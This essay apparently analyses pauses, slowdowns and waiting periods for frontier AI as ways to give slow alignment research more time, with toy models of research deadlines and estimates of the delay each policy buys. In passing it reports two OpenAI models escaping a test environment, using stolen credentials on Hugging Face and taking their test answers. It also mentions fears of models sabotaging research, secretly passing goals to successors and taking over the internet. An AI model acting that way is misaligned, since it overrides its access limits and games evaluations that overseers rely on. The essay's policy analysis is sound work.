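# Pauses and slowdowns in AI development as a way to give slow alignment research more time

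## What does it mean to give alignment research more time?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to check that they do. A few research programmes may need a decade or more to produce usable results, but AI powerful enough that those results would come too late may arrive within a few years. One response is to delay such AI. Since 2022, researchers, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have proposed ways to do this, from a complete halt to a modest slowdown.

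The proposals concern frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. These models need a great deal of compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train, study and run AI models.

Giving alignment research more time means postponing its deadline, the date after which unfinished work comes too late because AI beyond reliable human control could already exist. A research programme's maturation time is how long it needs, counting from now, until its results are ready to use. A programme with a maturation time of twelve years will miss a deadline eight years away unless something postpones the deadline by at least four years. The delay from a policy is the number of months or years by which it postpones the deadline, and this can be much shorter than the time the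 policy is in force.

Nobody knows how long alignment researchers have, though estimates have shortened. In a 2022 post on AI strategy, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez assumed that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, would probably arrive in 5 to 15 years. In July 2026, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts thought an "intelligence explosion" was plausible within two years (reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The shorter estimate is based on recursive self-improvement, which Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes as AI systems taking over meaningful parts of the design and training of their successors, so that each generation may build the next faster than people could.

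### Fast work and slow agendas

Much alignment work is fast. Researchers notice a fault in a current model, try the obvious remedies, and apply what they learn to the next model. This work includes testing whether a model can or will do something dangerous, having people or software monitor what it does and raise an alarm, and changing training to remove a particular unwanted behavior. Larsen and colleagues describe an early example in which a team led by Beth Barnes set out to build tests of when a model might be dangerous, in the hope that a company would hold back a model if the results were alarming.

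A slow agenda is an alignment research programme that its supporters expect to take many years to produce usable results. Mathematical theories of agency are one example. Researchers try to say exactly what it means for a system to have a goal, how the goal could stay fixed while the system's picture of the world changes, and how a system could remain corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. Another example is a theory of how neural networks work that is general enough to predict the behaviour of a model nobody has built yet. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is only partly a slow agenda. Inspecting one current model can be quick, but Larsen and colleagues list interpretability that carries over to advanced systems among the core unsolved problems.

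One unusual slow agenda aims to raise human intelligence instead of studying AI, either biologically or by running human minds on computers, so that people can do better research. Raymond Arnold discusses this in *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* as one of the few technologies that might let humanity approach superintelligence by enhancing human minds.

Arnold also argues that slow work may be unavoidable. Safeguards that hold when the next model is slightly stronger may break when it is vastly stronger, and on this view developers will then need precise concepts that quick trial and error does not supply. Arnold draws on Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who claims that some research depends on one person thinking deeply for a long time and connecting many ideas. Such work needs serial time, meaning calendar time for steps that must follow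 one another, which extra researchers cannot shorten. Arnold asks whether alignment might need 10 to 30 years of it.

The support for that range is thin, since it comes from an impression of how long deep conceptual work has taken in the past rather than a count of cases. Arnold does clearly record a disagreement. Arnold regards 15% as a defensible low estimate of the chance that aligning superhuman AI requires a pause of 10 to 30 years. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, first put the chance at about 5% and later at 2 to 5%, but thought it might be much more likely that the problem takes at least some years of serial research with models stronger than today's. These are personal guesses, but even the lower ones allow some chance that slow work is needed.

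Drake Thomas, a colleague of Hatfield-Dodds, raised a different doubt with Arnold. Perhaps a moderately capable AI can help align a slightly more capable one, and that one the next, until AI is useful enough to end the dangerous period. If so, nobody needs a complete theory beforehand. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who also works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, puts great weight on AI doing alignment research. But he points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that even if AI systems do most or all of the work, the time they have still matters. Automation could shorten maturation times a good deal without eliminating them.

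### Pauses, slowdowns and postponed models

A pause halts the development of more capable models, while a slowdown continues it at a reduced rate. In the 2026 debate, the usual word for a slowdown is "pacing". Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, described a slowdown in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox as AI research at a regular pace, with progress every year but no explosion.

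Suppose that AI beyond human control is two years away at the present rate of progress. A one-year pause that every developer observes would delay it to three years from now. Halving the rate of progress would delay it to four years from now if the slowdown lasted the whole time, but only to two and a half if it lasted one year. A long slowdown can therefore give alignment research more time than a short pause. Actual policies will usually add less time than in this example, because some developers may carry on regardless, and because chips that accumulate during a pause can speed up progress afterwards.

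Postponing a model's release or suspending access to it may not give alignment research more time. These measures keep the model from customers, but they do not by themselves stop the company from using it internally, including to build its successor. In the summer of 2026, Nolan reports, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and the government forced OpenAI to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6.

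A dangerous loss of control can also happen before a model is released. Nolan describes an incident in which two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased research system, broke out of a test environment. They then used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to their test.

Postponing a training run gives alignment research some more time, but possibly very little if the company's other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a model to estimate that a six-week postponement gains two to three days. The time gained depends on whether a measure slows the research that makes AI more capable, and at how many developers.

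AI development can also slow down without anyone declaring a halt. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) uses "slowing down" to include slower progress overall, moving people and money from the riskiest work to other work, and stopping work on certain kinds of systems until there is strong confidence that they are safe.

### Why the deadline is a variable

The date when very powerful AI arrives depends on many decisions, though forecasters often present it as though it didn't. The most tangible of these decisions involve compute. Frontier research needs large quantities of it, and Carlsmith notes that the chips come from a very specific supply chain, which gives leverage to anyone who wants to restrain development. Investors can also fund less of the work, and researchers can decline to do it or move to something else.

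Laws can also make AI developers wait until they have enough evidence of safety. Carlsmith thinks it is reasonable to require an AI company to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and to make it illegal to go ahead until a neutral third party has certified that case.

AI companies' own choices also affect timelines. Larsen and colleagues wrote that timelines depend largely on how worried the companies' leaders and researchers are, and on whether they have workable safety measures to adopt. One choice they discuss is whether to publish research. Google's PaLM model gained about 15% in speed from a design idea that was already public, and would not have had that gain if the inventors had kept the idea to themselves. "Largely" is probably too strong for 2026. As Nolan's experts explain, a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to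 less cautious rivals, so the worries of any one company's leaders matter less than the post implies.

Grace argues from history that commercial pressure need not be too strong for a pause or slowdown to work. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Scientists have barely pursued human cloning in any country, even though countries have no explicit agreement to hold back. Valuable work can also sit idle without deliberate restraint. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. These cases show that people don't always build whatever is valuable as fast as they can. They are weaker evidence about AI, because several rich companies and at least two powerful states are already competing and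 the first products already have an enormous market.

### From "buying time" to "pacing the frontier"

The idea took shape among people who worried about AI and had mostly put their hopes in technical solutions. In 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued instead that many alignment researchers should turn to "buying time", since an extra year would give everyone in the field more time at once. Grace wrote that December that the people around her had long dismissed attempts to slow AI down, while taking on the enormous difficulties of alignment with enthusiasm. She tentatively concluded that the first guess about whether to try should be a strong "probably", and that the option deserved much more thought before anyone rejected it.

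Grace also collected the objections, most of which people still raise. Restraint might slow the most careful developers and let reckless ones take the lead. Worldwide coordination looked very hard. Safety work might be most productive just before dangerous AI exists, which would make an early delay a waste.

The first call for a pause to reach a wide public came on 22 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. The letter, which has gathered 31,810 signatures, proposed that companies and independent experts use the time to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, while researchers concentrated on making existing systems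 safer and easier to interpret. All of this is fast work, as expected for a six-month pause. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute had no time limit. Its more than 134,000 signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

Until 2026, most of the pressure for a slowdown came from outside the leading AI companies or from their junior employees. That changed on 28 July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies. Its 1,171 early signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. They warned that once AI automates AI research, progress could be too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that society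 might then need the option to slow down, but that competition discourages any company or country from doing so alone, and the tools for doing so together do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

The signatories did not ask for an immediate pause or slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Mowshowitz thinks this restraint made the broad support possible, since people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or when to act. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

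In an early count that Mowshowitz reprints, the statement's signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on LinkedIn employee numbers. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. The statement is therefore good evidence of what many leading researchers would sign, but little evidence of the views of the workforce as a whole. Soares thought even this text was too soft, and asked what use security measures and oversight would be once recursive self-improvement was seriously under way.

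In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

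The plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so they could verify its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where there are legal obstacles. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and stressed that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

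Of all the texts in this history, the essay answers most directly what extra time is for. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had then. It would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models about what goes wrong and how to build AI well, so an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Because this argument relies on experiments on existing models, it supports a delay for fast work but does not apply to a theory of agency, which would have gained from extra years in 2023 just as it would now.

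White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed Amodei's call, while policymakers had mixed reactions. In a letter published that month by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws also urged the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately. They wanted the companies to keep cooperating until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities.

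Others thought a slowdown far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls comparing the September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei again favoured slowing down and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

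People who favor slowing AI development by a year or two and people who favor a full stop disagree partly about alignment research itself. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the research. Whether a delay could help that much depends on how long companies, governments and international agreements can make it last, and on how people would use the time. For example, a two-year delay spent entirely on fixing current models would do little to advance a theory that takes fifteen years to develop.

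## Why would a delay raise the value of slow research?

A delay helps research most when the results would otherwise arrive slightly too late. It helps much less if the work would be finished in time anyway, or is still decades from completion. Researchers can only guess how long an agenda will take, so a natural measure of the benefit is how much the delay changes the chance of finishing in time.

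### The chance of finishing in time

Let T be the number of years until the deadline and d the delay in years, assuming for now that the delay is certain. Let F(t) be the chance that the agenda's results are ready within t years. The chance of finishing in time is F(T) without the delay and F(T + d) with it.

The density of this distribution, f, is the rate at which F rises, so a short delay adds about f(T) per unit of time to the chance that an agenda matures by the deadline. For example, if an agenda has a 6% chance of maturing in the year after the original deadline, a one-month delay adds about half a percentage point.

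Suppose the deadline is four years away and there are three research agendas. The fast one takes 1 to 3 years, the slow one 5 to 15, and the very slow one 25 to 35, with every length in each range equally likely. These numbers are made up for illustration.

| Agenda | Maturation time | No delay | 1-year delay | 2-year delay | 6-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 to 3 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
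| Slow | 5 to 15 years | 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Very slow | 25 to 35 years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the slow agenda gains from a delay. The first year adds nothing, because the agenda needs at least five years, but each of the next ten years adds 10 percentage points to its chance of success. Two policies that each delay AI by one year can therefore be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. The short-delay rule can also mislead here, since f(4) is zero even though a six-year delay raises the chance of success to 50%.

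This calculation assumes that the delay postpones the deadline without slowing the agenda. Some slowdowns do both, and they help only if they slow dangerous AI more than they slow the agenda. Yudkowsky (2013) asked in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* whether a weaker world economy would help researchers build "Friendly AI", his term for AI with good goals, before someone builds a dangerous kind. One commenter replied that if everything slows in the same proportion, the race takes longer but ends the same way. In the example, if everything takes half again as long, the deadline moves from four years to six, but the slow agenda needs at least seven and a half years instead of five.

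### When effort and delay are complements

A delay can make a research agenda more likely to succeed without making an extra researcher on it more valuable. Effort and delay are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. Whether they are complements or substitutes depends on what the extra effort does.

Extra effort might make success more likely without speeding up the work, for instance because more careful people do it. If the chance of success is proportional to effort e, the value of the agenda is e · F(T + d). One more unit of effort then adds F(T + d), which grows with the delay at the rate f(T + d). This rate, the cross-derivative, is a probability density and so is never negative, which means that effort and delay are never substitutes in this case. In the example, effort on the slow agenda is wasted without a delay,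 but with a six-year delay each unit is worth half of what it would be with unlimited time.

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argue that a year's delay gives everyone in the field an extra year. They add that the best alignment researchers may be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, so most of the benefit of a delay comes through a few people. They recommended that 40 to 60% of alignment researchers work on buying time. But if a delay is worth more when more people are doing research, each researcher who switches to buying time lowers the value of the time gained. The advice makes sense only if people with promising agendas keep working on them, which Larsen and colleagues also recommend.

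Extra effort might instead save time. If e is the number of years saved, the value is F(T + d + e), so a year saved has the same effect as a year of delay. The cross-derivative is now f′(T + d + e), the slope of the density. Effort and delay are therefore complements while the density is rising and substitutes after it peaks.

The slow agenda illustrates both situations. A one-year delay alone achieves nothing, and neither does saving one year of work, but together they bring the chance of success to 10%. With a ten-year delay, the chance is 90%. Either another year of delay or one year of saved work raises it to 100%, so doing both adds nothing more. In between, each extra year adds 10 percentage points, whether it comes from delay or saved work.

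Extra effort can also go into separate attempts. Suppose several groups pursue different agendas, each with the same chance of success as the slow agenda, and only one needs to succeed. If their chances are independent, extending the delay from two years to six raises the overall chance of success by 40 percentage points with one group and 60 with three, but only 35 with ten, because ten groups already have a 65% chance after two years. Adding groups therefore makes a longer delay more valuable in a small field but less valuable in a large one.

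There are more general reasons to expect delay and research to be substitutes. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that when nobody knows even roughly how much work a problem needs, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work done. An extra unit of work therefore raises the chance by an amount inversely proportional to that total. A later deadline lets the field do more work, so each piece of work adds less to the chance of a solution.

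Cotton-Barratt asked five researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute how much more work AI safety would receive if AI came in 20 to 70 years instead of within 20. Their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much, with a median of 10. At the median, an extra unit of work adds a tenth as much to the chance of success if AI comes in the later period. This applies to work that doesn't attract other work. In a second model, early work draws in more people and raises the total by a fixed percentage from then on, and a delay neither raises nor lowers its benefit.

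*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research group Forethought, predicts that with more time, governments and philanthropists would put more into reducing the risk of an AI takeover, leaving fewer great opportunities for anyone else. But it also says that strategies with a slow payoff, such as outreach to students, are worth more if AI comes later.

These views are compatible. With Cotton-Barratt's logarithm, the density is highest at the start and then falls. A slow agenda is different if part of it takes a known minimum of time. In an article for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt notes that a task with a predictable part and a part of unknown difficulty must be at least as difficult as the predictable part. The density is zero up to that minimum, so it must rise before it falls. Effort and delay are therefore most likely to be complements for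 an agenda that is currently on course to miss the deadline.

### How long do hard theoretical problems take?

Nobody has measured F for an alignment agenda, but mathematics provides some evidence. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal describes how the research group AI Impacts listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians posed and settled them. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely, so about half of the conjectures open at any time are still open 117 years later.

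An exponential density falls from the start, so an agenda that followed this curve would need no minimum amount of time before it could succeed. Its chance of success within four years would be about 2.3%, and a six-year delay would raise this to about 5.8%, a little under 0.6 percentage points per year. Any delay would help, but only slightly, and effort that saved years of research would be a weak substitute for delay.

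This is only a rough guide to alignment. The list contains conjectures that people remember, and Bergal warns that these may be unusually hard, or may be more memorable because someone solved them. A conjecture is also a precise question from the start, whereas researchers working on a theory of agency are still looking for the right questions.

Past rates of progress may also be a poor guide to the future now that AI does mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), OpenAI announced on 1 August that its unreleased model Astra had made ten further mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Noga Alon told the magazine that such models are dramatically changing how people do mathematical research. A research agenda that resembles mathematics could therefore mature much sooner than past rates suggest.

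### Why more researchers may not replace time

A delay is more valuable to a slow research agenda when extra money and people can't speed it up. In a 2022 note on differential technological development (advancing protective technology faster than dangerous technology), Nate Soares argued that they often can't. He distinguished parallel work, which many people can do at once, from work that needs serial time. According to *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, he accepted that some alignment research becomes easier with more researchers or more realistic AI to study, but thought that deep conceptual work has historically taken individuals decades.

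Suppose a project needs 400 person-years of experiments and, separately, three conceptual steps of four years each. A hundred people can finish the experiments in four years, and 400 people can finish them in one. The project takes twelve years either way, because the conceptual steps must be done in order. These serial steps set a minimum maturation time that more effort cannot shorten. If the deadline is ten years away, hiring more experimenters will not let the project finish in time, but a two-year delay will.

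The distinction also matters for a common defence of work on AI capabilities. Some researchers say this work helps alignment on balance because more capable models give alignment researchers better material to study. If such work halved the number of experiments needed in the illustration but brought the deadline forward by a year, the project would miss its deadline by three years instead of two. Soares made this objection in general terms, and it is correct wherever the serial steps are the bottleneck, though the trade could be good where experiments are the bottleneck.

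Yudkowsky used the distinction in 2013 to explain why slower economic growth might help safety. He expected Friendly AI to depend more on mathematics and insight, while developers of dangerous AI could assemble many separate pieces and make more use of raw computing power. Growth pays for more people and machines, which would speed up dangerous AI more than safety research. He said he would prefer a default deadline of 2055 to one of 2035. His argument is also a reply to the commenter who expected everything to slow in proportion, provided that safety research is more serial than the development of dangerous AI.

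That is hard to establish. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that institutions such as peer review already let many people divide work that looks serial, and that mathematicians have explored new areas quickly as a result. A reply in the forum discussion *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* cites an interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject the idea.

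The philosopher Toby Ord took a middle position in a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project. He compared deep research to a skyscraper, where builders must complete the structure of one storey before starting the next. But he was least certain of this effect among the effects of timing he considered, and the examples he knew from business suggested starting a couple of years early at most. Some conceptual work plausibly has a minimum duration, but the evidence that the minimum is decades comes mostly from interpreting the history of ideas.

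### Agendas that a delay would not rescue

Some agendas are too slow for any likely delay to help. The very slow agenda in the example would need a delay of more than 21 years to have any chance. The plan to raise human intelligence biologically may be a real case. Carlsmith points out that researchers would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced people, and then wait for those people to do the alignment research. He expects this to take more than a decade and doubts that governments could sustain restraint for several decades.

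Extra effort can sometimes speed up such an agenda enough for a delay to matter. Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on running human minds on computers, and thinks a massive increase could make a major difference. Suppose extra effort cut 20 years from the very slow agenda. It would still finish just too late for a four-year deadline, and a six-year delay without the extra effort wouldn't help. Both together would give it a 50% chance of finishing in time. But if the extra effort can't save that much time, an expected delay of a few years is no reason to fund the agenda.

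Even a theory of agency finished in time adds little if fast work is enough to make advanced AI safe, so the gain from a delay has to be multiplied by the chance that slow work is needed. Raymond Arnold's low estimate of 15% and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's 2 to 5% are only rough stand-ins for this chance, because they were guesses about the need for a pause of ten years or more. With 15%, the 50-point gain from a six-year delay becomes 7.5 points, or 1.25 points per year of delay. With 2 to 5%, it is about 0.2 to 0.4 points per year.

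Carlsmith estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The low end is based on the risk from other threats to civilization, which he puts at about 0.1% per year and which safe superintelligence might remove. The high end is based on the roughly 0.75% of people who die each year, some of whom safe superintelligence might save. If finishing the slow agenda would avert the catastrophe, Arnold's figure justifies a six-year delay by either standard, even if the delay does nothing for fast work. With Hatfield-Dodds's figures, whether the delay is justified depends on how much weight one gives to people alive today compared with future generations.

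An agenda may also rest on a mistake. F measures the chance that results are ready, not that they are right. If there is a 50% chance that the slow agenda's basic concepts are wrong, a six-year delay gives it a 25% chance of producing something useful, and no delay can raise that above 50% unless researchers discover the error and start again. The new agenda would also need time to mature. If they discover the error after four years and the replacement also takes 5 to 15 years, a six-year delay would give the replacement only a 10% chance of finishing in time.

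Ord calls a related problem nearsightedness. People who work on a distant risk don't yet know what form it will take, so they may choose the wrong problem, or do by hand what later tools would make easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades early could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. By that reasoning, researchers who expect a long delay should spend part of it finding out which agenda to pursue. But research that requires a long series of steps can't be put off until the risk is clearer, so its supporters have to accept a greater chance of being wrong.

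### If AI does most of the research

Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are so scarce and slow that, without AI's help, harder versions of the problem would take a very large amount of time. Automation can make delay more important, even though it shortens the time research takes to mature.

Suppose that after three years AI speeds up work on the slow agenda fivefold. By the four-year deadline, the field has done the equivalent of eight years of human work, and the agenda has a 30% chance of success. A one-year delay adds the equivalent of five more years and raises the chance to 80%, whereas without AI the same delay did not raise it at all. The factor of five is only an illustration, though Larsen and colleagues thought it plausible that a year of alignment research with AI assistants would be worth 5 to 10 times as much as a year in 2022. If AI sped up the work fifteenfold, the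 agenda would finish before the original deadline without a delay.

Whether AI can speed up slow research that much depends again on how much of the work must be done in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements over several rounds. Similarly, parts of an AI experiment must wait for earlier computations, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can combine their results and avoid repeating one another's work.

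Copies of one model also tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that one Einstein working alongside a Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins. He still expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. This could allow a large but limited one-time increase in the number who can usefully work at once. Trammell notes that there has been very little research on how quickly the limit on that number could rise.

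The same limits would slow research on AI capabilities, and so might postpone the deadline. The outcome depends on which kind of research the limits slow more. Developing a theory of agency requires few long training runs, so AI might speed it up more than experimental work. But people would still have to judge whether the theory was right, and a new set of concepts is harder to check than a proof.

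AI could also make unfinished work useful. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that people could direct future AI researchers to continue an incomplete agenda. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. If Nesov is right, the zeros in the table are too pessimistic, because even a one-year delay could help the slow agenda by giving people more time to clarify its ideas before AI took over the research.

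One respondent to Nesov's post accepted that some prior thought is better than none, but guessed that short timelines still cut the usefulness of slow research by about a factor of ten. The respondent also said that an agenda with flawed foundations might entrench bad ideas in the AI's later work. In that case, human researchers would get the most value from an extra year before the handover by testing those foundations.

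## How much delay can companies and a single government buy?

Estimates of how much time one company or one government could give alignment research range from two or three days to about a year. Much of the difference depends on whether a measure restricts one training run, the AI models that help with research, or the compute that all of the research needs.

### Postponing a training run

Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei, its CEO, announced the decision on 30 November in a passage reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, and planned to use the six weeks mainly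 to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run it. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would postpone the run further if needed, the latter reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may fairly describe the commercial risk, but the deadline moves by only the two to three days mentioned earlier. That estimate is the median from a model built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. Lifland, a member of the group, thinks the figure is slightly too low.

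The gap is so large because Anthropic's researchers can still run experiments, improve existing models through later stages of training, and look for better training methods. The postponed run will then start with whatever they have found by January. The company loses the help of a stronger model for six weeks. Suppose this model would have made research 6% faster than the models available in the meantime. Work that would have taken a little under 40 days with the new model would then take 42, so the postponement would set research back about 2.4 days. The 6% is made up to match Lifland's result. If the new model would have made research 50% faster, the postponement would set research back 14 days.

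Even two or three days may be an overestimate. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false announcement this public would probably prompt someone to blow the whistle. The postponement also binds only Anthropic, so it doesn't move the deadline if another company is the first to build AI that can't be reliably controlled. The six weeks may still be well spent, since better security and alignment for one model are useful even if the deadline doesn't move.

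### Waiting before a new model does research

Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment. In the passages Häggström quotes, Amodei also proposes a waiting period set by law, initially 60 to 90 days, which a qualified government agency could lengthen substantially. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement by delaying the use of each new model in developing its successor.

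Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new AI model. It is shorter than all the waits combined because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

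Suppose a company waits 14 days before using each new model, and each model makes research twice as fast as its predecessor did. During each wait, researchers using the older model do work that would have taken 7 days with the new one, so the wait delays progress by 7 days. Over six generations of models, the delay adds up to 42 days. If each model made research only 25% faster, the total would be about 17 days. Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, gets 84 days for the same six generations by assuming that no progress happens during a wait. He presents this as a generous figure and still considers it hopelessly inadequate.

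In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting produces about 2.6 days of delay under the 14-day rule and 2.1 under the 60-day rule. A longer wait therefore produces more total delay, with somewhat diminishing returns.

The delay also depends on which milestone marks the deadline. Lifland estimates it separately for a superhuman AI researcher, which would fully automate AI research, and for AI that could do nearly all white-collar work. If companies kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the median delay would be about two weeks for the AI researcher and four weeks for the automation of white-collar work. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the medians are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These longer figures assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. All of the estimates have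 wide distributions. Because the delay is shorter at the earlier milestone, a rule that looks useful for delaying superintelligence may do little if people lose control at that point.

A law would have to define when the wait begins. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a developer file a hash of the model's weights, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact version, with an auditor. For a fixed number of days afterwards, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that arise in swarms of agents or very long tasks, take longer to show up. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early to deal with a specific incident.

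Under this scheme, the developer can keep training the model during the wait. annawang decided against blocking training because developers would then submit fewer intermediate versions for testing, and improved algorithms would pile up unused. These reasons are sensible, but allowing training limits the delay, because the developer can improve the next version while the auditor examines the last one.

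Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, propose a far longer lag, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. They value the lag partly for the delay and partly because it would postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or secretly give its successor its own goals. Even a short wait provides some of that protection if testers can find the problem in time.

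### Limits on perplexity

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on common limits to how good their models may become, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. For each word or word fragment in a test text, the tester records the probability the model gave it beforehand. The pretraining loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid developers from going below a set value.

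Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea of shared measures but doubts that loss is enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

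A perplexity limit can miss large gains in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly equal. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit would not have prevented that part of the gain. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that the limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the time to find better training methods.

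The most detailed criticism comes from supporters of the proposal. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version in which companies train no model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough that later training alone could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That AI could then probably build more capable AI without crossing the limit. In that case, even a permanent limit would delay the deadline only briefly.

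Companies could also game the measure. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it would give zero probability to a letter that does appear, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick, but a company could also change how it splits text into fragments, or train the model to predict something other than the next fragment. It may then be unclear whether the company is cheating or has just changed its methods. Larsen and colleagues would want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out any abilities the company had hidden.

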